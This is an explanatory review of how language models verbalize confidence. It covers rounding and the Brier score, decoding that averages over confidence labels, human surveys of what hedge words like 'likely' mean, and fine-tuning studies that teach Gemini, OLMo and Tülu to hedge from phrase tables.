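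GPT-3's percentages were not well calibrated, so rounding them could have helped. Suppose the model gives 43% for some answers and 57% for others, but both groups are right equally often. Replacing both numbers with 50% then removes only noise. When the noise is spread evenly over the interval, this improves the score by $w^2/12$, the same 0.33 points by which rounding worsens it when the percentages reflect real differences in accuracy. Either way the average effect is small, so most of the gaps must come from what the two versions learned in training.

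Poor calibration raised the Brier score much more than rounding did. After training on Multiply-divide, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on Multi-answer was 40.7 percentage points for percentages and 30.2 for names. By the formula above, these gaps add at least 16.6 and 9.1 points to the Brier score, since the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. The difference between these two minimums is large enough to account for the names' 5.8-point lead.

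*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to models that state only a few different numbers. The expected extra penalty is at least the squared distance between the true probability and the nearest number the model uses. For example, if a model trained on hard arithmetic never states more than 60%, its expected extra penalty on an answer with a 90% chance of being right is at least 9 points, even though its format allows every whole percentage.

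In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy human forecasts lose when rounded. They rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events by 1,832 people to the middle of an interval and calculated how much the Brier score rose on each question. The average rise was 1.9% with seven equal intervals, 11.8% with three and 31.4% with two. According to the formula, the rise with three intervals should be about 5.4 times the rise with seven, and the measured ratio was 6.2. That is fairly close, considering that the real forecasts were neither perfectly calibrated nor evenly spread.

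Rounding hurt the best forecasters most. Rounding the top 2%'s forecasts to seven equal intervals raised their Brier scores by 40.4% on average and by 10.2% on the median question. Their scores were low to begin with, so even a small increase was proportionally large. Using seven intervals that were narrower near 0% and 100% raised the average score by only 6.1%.

The same would apply to a language model that is nearly always right. An answer with a 99% chance of being right has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 if the model says 99%, and 0.018 if it has to round to 90%. Five equal intervals were adequate for GPT-3's arithmetic but would be a poor choice for such a model. Developers could keep five words and narrow the top interval.

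### Averaging over the possible labels

A model that outputs one of five labels has a probability for each of them. In the main fine-tuning experiments, Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and ignores the rest. They also tried expected-value decoding, which averages the values of the candidate labels, weighted by the model's probabilities. If $q_k$ is the probability of label $k$ and $m_k$ is the confidence it stands for, the result is

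$$\hat{c} = \sum_k q_k m_k$$

A model that puts half its probability on the label for 50% and half on the label for 70% thus gets a confidence of 60%, which matches none of the five labels.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) explains why the average is the better choice here. The most probable output is best when only an exact match counts, but the average minimizes the expected squared error. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the label for 30% and 0.4 to the label for 70%. Greedy decoding picks 30%, which has an expected squared error of 0.064. The average is 46%, which lowers the error to 0.038.

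The table shows what this did to the Brier scores, again multiplied by 100, for the versions trained on Add-subtract.

| Format | Multi-answer, greedy | Multi-answer, averaged | Multiply-divide, greedy | Multiply-divide, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 22.0 | 21.5 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Five names | 29.0 | 26.0 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Averaging gave the names intermediate values, but percentages still did better on Multi-answer and names still did better on Multiply-divide. This is further evidence that the shortage of levels did not cause the differences between the formats. The 3.0-point gain for names on Multi-answer is about nine times the average loss from rounding, so averaging did more than fill in the missing levels. The model's confidence was too low on that test, and averaging probably raised it by including some of the probability the model gave to higher names. On Multiply-divide,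 the average gap between confidence and accuracy for names grew from 10.6 to 13.3 percentage points.

The method may slightly favor labels over percentages. Lin and colleagues described it as a weighted sum over the model's five most probable tokens, which is enough to cover all five labels but only a few of the possible percentages. *TRACT* (2025) notes that averaging can still leave large errors if ordinary fine-tuning produced the probabilities, because the usual loss ignores how far apart two numbers are. Some newer training losses account for that distance.

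Lin and colleagues also used averaging when they put examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. With 50 examples, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version. Fifty examples can't cover that many kinds of arithmetic, so GPT-3 probably already had some information about which answers were likely to be right, which it could express as well with a label as with a number.

A user who reads the answer doesn't benefit from averaging, because the text still contains only one label. A developer who can see the token probabilities does benefit. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, applied the method to percentages that Qwen3-32B stated when prompted. They averaged over the possible tens digits and units digits separately:

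$$\hat{c} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

This treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true because the model chooses the second digit after seeing the first.

On each of four classification tasks, the model stated at most 12 different percentages, while averaging produced between 630 and 2,227 different values. The extra values barely changed the usual scores (average AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE went from 0.235 to 0.234), but they made it easier to choose a cut-off. On a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, a developer who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7% of the answers with the stated percentages and 28.1% with the averages.

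### Three words against finer scales in 2026

Wang and colleagues later compared formats using Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. Using the same training data, they varied only how the confidence was written: as "low", "medium" or "high", as a whole number from 0 to 9, or as a probability in steps of 0.05 or 0.01. They first fine-tuned the model on its own answers, with equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and good Brier scores. Balancing the examples avoids the shortage of high percentages that may have hurt GPT-3.

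The training questions were all mathematical. The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematical questions and eight sets of other questions.

| Format | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.159 | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.677 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.141 | 0.841 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Steps of 0.05 | 0.121 | 0.861 | 0.193 | 0.712 |
| Steps of 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

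The three words have the worst score in every column, but their ECE depends partly on how Wang and colleagues scored them, counting "low", "medium" and "high" as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. If answers marked "high" are right 95% of the time, this choice alone adds a gap of 0.20. When they skipped fine-tuning and used only reinforcement learning, the words had the lowest ECE on the other questions, at 0.241 against 0.328 for probabilities. As with GPT-3, the better-calibrated format depended on the training and the test.

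AUROC is a fairer measure here because it doesn't depend on the values chosen for the words. The words still scored lower, and having only three levels produces many ties. On math, moving from three words to ten numbers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the words and the finest scale, and moving from steps of 0.05 to steps of 0.01 added almost nothing. This suggests that three levels are too few, whether they are words or numbers. A version trained on just three numbers would show whether the words had any effect, but Wang and colleagues did not include one.

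## What probability people attach to a hedge

In that comparison, the researchers chose the values for "low", "medium" and "high" themselves. For ordinary hedges, a developer can ask readers what probability they attach to each one and build a phrase table from the answers. The idea comes from intelligence work and long predates language models.

### Kent's table for intelligence reports

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials behind it, had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he learned that a State Department planner had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

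Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and proposed tying hedges to numerical ranges as a remedy. He and a colleague first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and kept five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

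These ranges leave gaps, which would be a problem for anyone using the table to write training data. No phrase covers 15%, for example. Kent was also inconsistent about "unlikely", which he listed as a synonym of "probably not", at 30%, but elsewhere in the article said meant about 25%.

Two of Kent's rules apply directly to language models. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned combinations such as "serious possibility". In a numeric format, the only equivalent is to leave the number out. He also ruled that in double hedges such as "we believe it likely", "likely" alone should set the odds. If each part means 75%, multiplying them gives 56%, which isn't what the writer means. Models also write "I think it's probably", and a table of single phrases doesn't show how to score that.

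### Asking people for numbers

Kent's table prescribed how analysts should write. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion to Kent's article, reports a survey of how people understood the words. In it, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers chose a probability for each of 41 expressions, in steps of ten points. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one, and only 16 expressions met that standard. Among analysts, 99% agreed on "almost certainly" and 90% on "probably", but only 53% agreed on "possibly" and 49% on "serious possibility". Policy officers, for whom the analysts wrote, tended to give lower numbers. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, while the analysts' was 90%.

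Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) asked 188 people to assign probabilities to 41 phrases. "Quite likely" was rated 0.79 and "quite unlikely" 0.11, though the second would be 0.21 if the two were symmetric. A developer building a table of phrases and their probabilities therefore can't calculate the value for an "unlikely" phrase by subtracting the value for its "likely" counterpart from 1.

A single number also doesn't show how vague a phrase is to one reader. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) describes each phrase with a curve called a membership function. The curve is at 1 for probabilities the phrase definitely covers, 0 for those it definitely doesn't, and in between for partial fits. One reader's curve for "likely" might be at 1 for 75%, 0.4 for 60% and 0 for 40%.

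Wallsten and colleagues found the curves by showing people pairs of spinners, each with a probability drawn as a share of the circle, and asking which spinner a phrase described better and by how much. The curves then predicted how the same people would choose between two phrases for one spinner. The curves differed widely from person to person, but each person's curves were stable, so careless answering doesn't explain the disagreement.

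Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, compared three ways of measuring the probabilities people attach to 18 phrases. They asked for the best single number for each phrase, the range of numbers it could cover, and the phrases that suited each multiple of 5%. The three methods gave highly consistent results, which suggests that the choice of method matters little. They also found that "probable" and "likely" meant the same thing. The table that Chaudhry and colleagues used for training puts "likely" above "probably", a distinction that readers probably won't notice.

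Two newer surveys measured the probability people attach to common hedges. Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider surveyed 123 people, mostly undergraduates, on social media in 2019 for the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) contains data from an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave numbers for 19 phrases, and Thimons tabulated the answers in *Tidy Tuesday* (2026). All values below are percentages.

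| Hedge | Kent's range | University of Illinois survey: median (middle half of answers) | Kucharski's quiz: median (middle 80% of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99 | 95 (90–98) | 95 (90–99) |
| Highly likely | 87–99 | 90 (80–95) | 90 (75–95) |
| Likely | 63–87 | 70 (65–75) | 75 (60–85) |
| Probable | 63–87 | 70 (60–75) | 75 (60–85) |
| About even | 40–60 | 50 (50–50) | 50 (50–50) |
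| Might happen | no odds | not asked | 40 (15–60) |
| Unlikely | 20–40 | 20 (10–30) | 20 (5–30) |
| Highly unlikely | not listed | 5 (5–10) | 5 (1–20) |

The medians in the two surveys never differ by more than 5 points, so a table can give the typical reading of these phrases fairly well. Individual readers are harder to predict. One in ten people in the quiz put "likely" at 60% or below, and one in ten put it at 85% or above. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread, with a median of 60% and the middle 80% of answers running from 25% to 80%. Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the phrase officially means a 40% to 50% chance in the UK.

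Neither survey sampled the general public. Most people who took the quiz and gave their background were native English speakers, and many were highly educated. The values are also rough, since 86% of the answers in the Illinois survey ended in 0 or 5. Some people misread phrases, for example taking "highly unlikely" for "highly likely". Kucharski removed extreme answers for this reason, while Thimons kept them all. Keeping them inflates Thimons's standard deviations for some phrases but has little effect on the medians.

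Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and averaged the probabilities people gave for 35 phrases. The averages rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies disagreed by more than chance would explain. Vogel and colleagues still describe the result as a consensus across studies, which is fair for the order of the phrases and their rough positions, but a developer can't tell from an average over studies how much two readers will differ.

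### What changes the reading of a phrase

Much of the variation in the probability attached to a hedge comes from differences between people. Dhami and Wallsten compared lists of phrases that people had built themselves. The phrases differed greatly, but those with the same rank had similar meanings, so one person's third-strongest phrase meant roughly the same as another's. A chatbot could in principle learn a user's ranking and choose its hedges accordingly.

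The probability people attach to a phrase can also depend on their language and country. Vogel and colleagues describe a study of 23 phrases in which British, Greek and Malaysian samples ranked the phrases in a fairly similar order but gave them considerably different probabilities. Nationality made little difference in Kucharski's English-language quiz, where Americans' estimates were about 1.03 times as high as Britons'.

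Readers also tend to read a phrase as a higher probability when the event is common, so "a good chance of rain" suggests a higher number in a wet month than in a dry one. They may also give a higher number when the outcome is severe. Wark, however, found little effect of context. For most of the expressions he checked, putting the expression in a sentence moved the most common answer by no more than 10 points, but he tried only one sentence for each. A table made from isolated phrases may work well for trivia but less well for medical answers.

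A hedge can convey more than a probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) includes politeness among the functions it reviews. A hedge can also direct attention towards the event or away from it. "There is a chance" draws attention to the event happening, and "it is doubtful" to its not happening, even if a reader would put both at 30%. People place both "possible" and "not certain" at around 40% to 50%, but "possible" is encouraging and "not certain" is a warning.

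Kent had noticed that an analyst who follows the table and wants to warn of a 30% chance of attack has to call the attack "improbable", which sounds more dismissive than the analyst intends. He advised using a few more words instead.

Models have the same difficulty whenever their best guess has a low probability. Suppose a model gives 1869 a 30% chance of being the year the Suez Canal opened, and every other year less. "It is unlikely that the canal opened in 1869" steers the user away from the best available answer, whereas "There is some chance that it opened in 1869" presents it as a guess worth checking. If the phrase table gives both hedges the same number, they get the same calibration score, so the developer has to choose the direction when writing the training examples.

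### Official definitions and the mixed format

An organization can try to remove the ambiguity by publishing definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of 66% to 100%, "very likely" as 90% to 100% and "unlikely" as 0% to 33%.

In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers adopt the IPCC's definitions of its probability phrases. They showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each phrase conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when people could consult the official table. Printing the defined range beside each phrase brought the answers closer to the intended meaning, though many still fell outside the range. A later study of more than 11,000 people in 24 countries found the same pattern.

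Even readers who know how hedges are defined may not follow the definitions. The Illinois page describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers familiar with Kent's scale gave probabilities for sentences about a Soviet invasion. Their answers did not follow the scale. Official reports usually print their definitions in a separate table, and *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that this doesn't always lead readers to interpret the terms consistently. A chatbot whose hedges were explained on a help page would have the same weakness.

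The IPCC results suggest training models to state a hedge and a percentage together. For a confidence label of 0.7, the training answer would be "It is likely (about 70%) that the Suez Canal opened in 1869." Users who read "likely" as 85% would see the intended number, and a program could extract it for scoring. Because the number supplies the precision, the hedge would only need to point in the right direction. A single number keeps more of the label's information than the IPCC's range, because "likely (66–100%)" would cover labels of both 0.7 and 0.95.

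The order of the hedge and the number would affect what the model learns. When the hedge comes first, the model picks a rough probability and then a number to match, so if it has wrongly written "unlikely", the number will probably be low too. When the number comes first, the phrase table almost entirely determines the hedge. Budescu and colleagues tested people reading climate reports, so their results are a reason to try the mixed format with chatbots but don't establish that it would work there.

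### One model scored with two tables

The choice of phrase table can change whether a model appears overconfident. Suppose a model says "likely" on 100 answers and 72 of them are right. The model appears underconfident if a developer's table puts "likely" between 50% and 75% and scores it at the midpoint, 62.5%. It appears overconfident if the developer instead uses the midpoint of the IPCC's definition, which is 83%.

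| Value of "likely" | Accuracy | Gap | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.72 | 0.095 | underconfident | 0.211 |
| 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.11 | overconfident | 0.214 |

The model's answers and wording are identical in both rows. The first developer might train the model to use stronger hedges, and the second weaker ones. The Brier scores barely differ because the two values are about equally far from 0.72. AUROC would be the same if both tables gave the hedges distinct values in the same order.

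A third developer could set "likely" to 0.72 because the model was right 72% of the time when it used the word. This would remove the gap on these answers, but the table would then describe the model's own usage, and a model that used "almost certain" for answers with a 40% chance of being right would also show no gap. To find out whether a model misleads people, the developer has to get the values from readers. The average answer for "likely" in Kucharski's quiz was 72.6%, so a typical reader would have taken the word to mean almost exactly how often this model was right.

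### Treating a hedge as a distribution

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single value for each hedge with a distribution over probabilities. A midpoint can't represent disagreement like that in one of the paper's examples, a survey of 142 radiologists in which 17.6% put "possibly" at 10% to 25% and 16.9% put it at 25% to 75%.

They use beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Given the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of people's answers, the parameters are

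$$\alpha = \mu\kappa, \qquad \beta = (1-\mu)\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{v} - 1$$

The concentration, $\kappa$, is the sum of the two parameters, and it is higher when people agree more. In Kucharski's quiz, "better than even" and "realistic possibility" had means of 58.1% and 57.0%, so they would look like near synonyms in a table of single values. But their standard deviations were 6.8 and 20.5 percentage points, which give concentrations of about 52 and 5.

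To calculate ECE with distributions, Wang, Lam and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 narrow bins. Each answer counts towards every bin in proportion to how much of its hedge's distribution falls there. With $P_n(m)$ for answer $n$'s share in bin $m$, the accuracy of the bin is

$$\text{accuracy}(m) = \frac{\sum_n P_n(m)\,y_n}{\sum_n P_n(m)}$$

The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE, except that each bin's weight is the total of its shares.

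This score rises when readers disagree, even if the model's hedges are right on average. For the 100 answers marked "likely", every bin has an accuracy of 0.72, because every answer has the same distribution. The score is therefore the average distance between 0.72 and the probabilities readers attach to "likely". With a beta distribution fitted to the quiz answers, that distance is about 0.08, although the distribution's mean is almost exactly 0.72. A model that stated "72%" on the same answers would score 0. The difference is a real drawback of using a vague word, but a developer who wants to know whether the model chose suitable hedges should also compare means. Wang, Lam and colleagues used means when they compared hedges with numeric confidence.

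They also tested the effect of changing the table. They prompted three models to answer science questions and choose a hedge, first with phrases and distributions from the Illinois survey, then with 12 phrases and distributions that GPT-4o had written.

| Model | ECE, survey table | ECE, GPT-4o's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.13 |

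Accuracy stayed within a point or so, while ECE fell by 40% or more. The list of phrases changed along with their values, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the values. Wang, Lam and colleagues conclude that models do better with phrases they propose and interpret themselves than with ones people provide. The ECE scores support this, but a user hasn't seen GPT-4o's table and will interpret "likely" as people do, so the lower ECE doesn't show that users would be better informed.

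The method can also correct a speaker's choice of hedges. For each pair of hedges, it calculates how much ECE would change if one replaced the other, then finds a set of replacements that lowers the error without changing the speaker's overall usage too much. For example, it might change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". The method works for people as well as models. In a test on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, with the more detailed CT scans as the reference, the correction for radiologists diagnosing fluid in the lungs was to replace some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may".

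### A phrase table rated mostly by models

Yeh and colleagues built a pipeline that rewrites answers with suitable hedges and stores each hedge as a beta distribution. Language models supplied the hedges, and one model then inserted each hedge into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The movie is good." Three small models each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, giving up to 180 ratings per hedge.

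Yeh and colleagues included human ratings of some hedges in the prompt to guide the models. On a separate task of rating whole statements, the models' ratings correlated strongly with people's (a rank correlation of 0.85). That test isn't fully independent, because the human ratings in the prompt came from the same research project. A high correlation also doesn't show that the spread of the ratings is right. The 180 ratings vary because of the sentences, the random sampling and the differences between three models, not because thousands of people disagree. Rating whole sentences can handle Kent's problem of double hedges, which is an advantage over rating phrases alone.

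To score single answers, Yeh and colleagues introduced Faithfulness Divergence. Despite the name, it compares the wording with whether the answer is right, whereas the faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues compares it with the model's consistency. It treats the hedge's distribution as a reader's belief, updates that belief once the reader learns the outcome, and measures how far it moved:

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot\text{KL}(\text{updated belief}\,\|\,\text{original belief})$$

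KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Multiplying it by the concentration increases the penalty for an error when readers agree on what the hedge means. On one set of questions, the product averaged 2.93 for wrong answers with high confidence and high agreement, and 0.49 for wrong answers with fairly high confidence and little agreement.

Faithfulness Divergence rewards underconfidence. For answers that are right 90% of the time, with a concentration of 20, the average divergence is 0.46 if the hedge conveys 90% but only 0.29 if it conveys 75%. The Brier score would favor the accurate hedge. A model trained to minimize Faithfulness Divergence would learn to say "likely" when it should say "highly likely". Yeh and colleagues say the measure is a diagnostic tool to use alongside calibration measures, not a training objective.

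## Gemini and OLMo trained to hedge from a phrase table

A phrase table can also turn a measured confidence into a hedge for a training answer. Chaudhry and colleagues used one in 2024 to fine-tune Google's Gemini 1.0. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did the same with the open models OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Both teams trained each model on its own answers with hedges added. Chaudhry and colleagues wanted the hedges to match how often the answers are right, while Eikema and colleagues wanted them to match how consistently the model gives those answers.

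### Gemini's confidence in its own answers

Chaudhry and colleagues used a small and a medium Gemini model, each with and without the later training that makes a model follow instructions. The models answered every training question four times. A second prompt then asked whether each answer was true or false, and the self-evaluation score is the probability of "true" as a share of the two options:

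$$s = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}$$

These scores were fairly well calibrated from the start. The medium model did better than the small one, and the versions without instruction training did better than those with it.

Chaudhry and colleagues then corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve $f$ that never falls as the score rises. Among all such curves, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on questions with known answers:

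$$\min_{f}\ \sum_i \bigl(y_i - f(s_i)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{where } f(s) \le f(s') \text{ whenever } s \le s'$$

Suppose equal numbers of answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 50%, 70%, 60% and 90% of them, respectively, are right. The answers scored 0.7 are right more often than those scored 0.8, so the method merges the two groups at 65%. A new answer with a score of 0.8 then gets a confidence label of 0.65, which the table maps to "probably". The correction can change the scores, but it can't rank a right answer above a wrong one that had a higher score.

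The method needs known answers only to fit the curve. Chaudhry and colleagues used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from AmbigQA, another set of factual questions. They also tried TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but the scores remained poorly calibrated after correction and they left it out of the fine-tuning. A model that has learned a misconception will presumably also rate it as true, and changing the hedges would not correct that rating.

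The researchers capped the number of examples at each level of the table so that common hedges wouldn't crowd out rare ones. On TriviaQA the cap was 2,000, which left between 7,590 and 12,556 examples per model. Unlike Mielke and colleagues with BlenderBot, they kept wrong answers in the training data, because removing them made no significant difference. A wrong answer labeled with low confidence is a good example of when to express doubt.

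The table itself reduces accuracy only slightly. Its widest level, "chances are about even", runs from 0.40 to 0.62. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, replacing each with the midpoint of its phrase's range would worsen the Brier score by about 0.003.

### Before, inside or after the answer

Chaudhry and colleagues made three versions of the training data, placing the hedge before the answer ("Probably: 1869" for the Suez Canal question), inside it ("It was probably 1869") or after it ("1869, probably"). They used a prompted language model to write the version with the hedge inside the answer, and only a template for the other two.

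In testing, the fine-tuned models answered 7,993 TriviaQA questions and 898 AmbigQA questions. Calibration error was lowest when the hedge came after the answer. With that placement, both sizes of Gemini were well calibrated, with or without instruction training, and needed no further correction. They produced calibrated confidence in one pass, which had previously taken a second prompt and a fitted curve.

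Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a hedge placed first affects which answer the model gives. They cite *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), which found that models answered less accurately after a phrase expressing high certainty than after a weaker one. A hedge placed last can't affect the answer, because the model has already written it.

A second explanation fits the result equally well. The self-evaluation score applies to one particular answer. A model that hedges first has to predict how it would rate an answer it hasn't written yet, whereas a model that hedges last can use the answer when choosing the hedge. Chaudhry and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Fixing the answers in advance and comparing only the hedges could do so.

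### Labels from repeated answers

Eikema and colleagues call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They used 5,654 questions from PopQA, mostly about who directed or wrote a work, and sampled ten answers to each. A smaller language model checked each answer against the other nine. Each answer's label was the share of those nine that did not contradict it, so the method did not require known correct answers.

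Nine comparisons allow only ten labels, from 0/9 to 9/9. Eikema and colleagues based their phrase table on the averages that Vogel and colleagues compiled. The table below shows how many of the other nine answers had to agree for each hedge. The last three columns show how often OLMo 2 13B used each level on 932 test questions after training, with the numeric version sorted into the same ranges.

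| Hedge | Range | Agreeing answers, of 9 | Hedge woven in | Hedge appended | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0–0.10 | 0 | 33.9% | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| Almost impossible | 0.10–0.20 | 1 | 20.3% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Unlikely | 0.20–0.30 | 2 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 23.1% |
| Somewhat doubtful | 0.30–0.40 | 3 | 15.9% | 15.1% | 21.8% |
| Possible | 0.40–0.55 | 4 | 7.2% | 7.1% | 23.7% |
| Likely | 0.55–0.70 | 5 or 6 | 6.4% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
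| Quite likely | 0.70–0.80 | 7 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Very likely | 0.80–0.90 | 8 | 7.5% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Certain | 0.90–1 | 9 | 1.8% | 7.9% | 0% |

For the woven-in version, another language model rewrote each answer to include its hedge, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of Anything Else." For the appended version, a template added a short sentence such as "It is very likely." Both training sets had a balanced mix of consistency levels, but the trained models used "impossible" about three times as often as a balanced set would suggest.

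Eikema and colleagues measured faithfulness with the score introduced by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. For an answer with a single claim, it is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

where $D$ is decisiveness and $C$ is consistency. GPT-5 judged how sure each answer sounded and which of 20 further samples contradicted it. The table shows the average faithfulness of OLMo 2 13B, with every level of consistency given equal weight.

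| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Untrained, asked to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained, hedge appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained, number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Training on PopQA carried over to the other two sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. The smaller OLMo gave similar results. Tülu 3 8B reached 0.71 with hedges woven into its answers but 0.59 with hedges appended to them, which was no better than when Eikema and colleagues simply asked it to hedge.

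The method did less well in a later test by another team. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) applied it to two other models and tested them on ten tasks, including mathematics. On a revised version of the faithfulness score, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.66 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.67. Llama's average accuracy stayed at 31%, but Qwen's fell from 55% to 38%.

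### Why the number scored highest

Eikema and colleagues got the 0.81 for numbers from a regression head, a small network that reads OLMo's internal vectors for the question and answer and outputs a value. They trained the head and OLMo together to minimize the squared error between that value and the consistency label. Because OLMo never wrote the number, the value is a confidence estimate but not verbalized confidence, and the 0.81 doesn't show that a model learns to write percentages more easily than hedges.

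The number was also easier to score. GPT-5 had to rate how sure each hedge sounded, while the number was used directly as $D$ in the formula. Eikema and colleagues mention this as a possible reason the number scored better.

The numbers also stayed near the middle and never exceeded 0.8, even for answers that the model gave every time. Squared error encourages this because, when the head can't distinguish a consistency of 0.5 from 1, its best output is the average of the two. The models that hedged had to use a single phrase, and they used extreme ones much more often.

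The faithfulness score rewards staying in the middle. Suppose a model expresses the same decisiveness $D$ in every answer. Because the score gives equal weight to every level of consistency, its average is approximately

$$1 - \int_0^1 |D - c|\,dc = \frac{1}{2} + D(1-D)$$

A model that always sounds half sure scores 0.75, compared with 0.5 for one that always sounds certain. A model that added "It is possible" to every answer would therefore beat the trained model with appended hedges, which scored 0.73, although the phrase would give the user no information. It would also beat the leading models of 2026, which typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 according to Yona and colleagues.

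The same formula gives a fairer comparison between the formats. If the woven-in hedges were shuffled at random among the answers, they would score about 0.65, judging by how often OLMo used each one. The numbers, shuffled the same way, would score about 0.70. The hedges actually scored 0.13 above chance and the numbers 0.11. These estimates are rough, and a difference of 0.02 is too small to favor hedges, but the numbers no longer lead by 0.03.

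Liu and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because the numbers were part of the text and both formats expressed the same estimates. They trained models to write a confidence score beside each sentence, then had a second model replace the scores with suitable hedges. Llama 3.1 8B's faithfulness was 0.84 with the numbers and 0.82 with the hedges, and Qwen3-8B's was 0.83 with both. Converting the numbers to hedges therefore made little difference to faithfulness, but the result doesn't show whether a model trained directly on hedges would have done as well.

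### Why the two studies disagree about placement

Gemini did best with hedges placed after the answer, while OLMo and Tülu did best with hedges woven into it. Eikema and colleagues suggest that woven-in hedges are easier to learn because they read more naturally, but that doesn't explain the Gemini result.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the judge, GPT-5. All the hedged examples in its instructions had the hedge inside the sentence. An appended hedge is a separate sentence, as in "Bruce Beresford directed Two of Us. It is impossible." GPT-5 could easily rate the first sentence as certain and overlook the second. Eikema and colleagues compared GPT-5's ratings with their own on 100 answers, but all of these came from the version with hedges inside the sentence.

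Their error counts suggest that this happened often. Of the 932 answers with appended hedges, 196 scored below 0.5 on faithfulness, compared with 50 for woven-in hedges. About 141 of the 196 ended in "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible." Such an answer can score this low either because the model gives it consistently and the hedge is wrong, or because the hedge is right and the judge misread it.

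In the first case, the untrained model would have scored better on the same question, because its answers are consistent and it states them flatly. But only about 21 answers with those two hedges scored worse than the untrained model's. The other 120 or so were probably inconsistent answers that had suitable hedges but that GPT-5 rated as sounding sure. This assumes that training changed the consistency of the answers little, as Eikema and colleagues found. If GPT-5 misread that many answers, appended hedges may have been as faithful as woven-in ones.

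The two studies also trained the models to express different things, one the consistency of a model's answers and the other whether a particular answer is right. Consistency depends largely on the question, so a model can often predict it before answering. Whether a particular answer is right depends more on the answer itself. Putting the hedge before the answer is therefore less of a disadvantage when the hedge expresses consistency. Most woven-in hedges do come before the answer, as in "It is likely that Woody Allen...", so they differ from appended hedges mainly in coming before the answer instead of after it.

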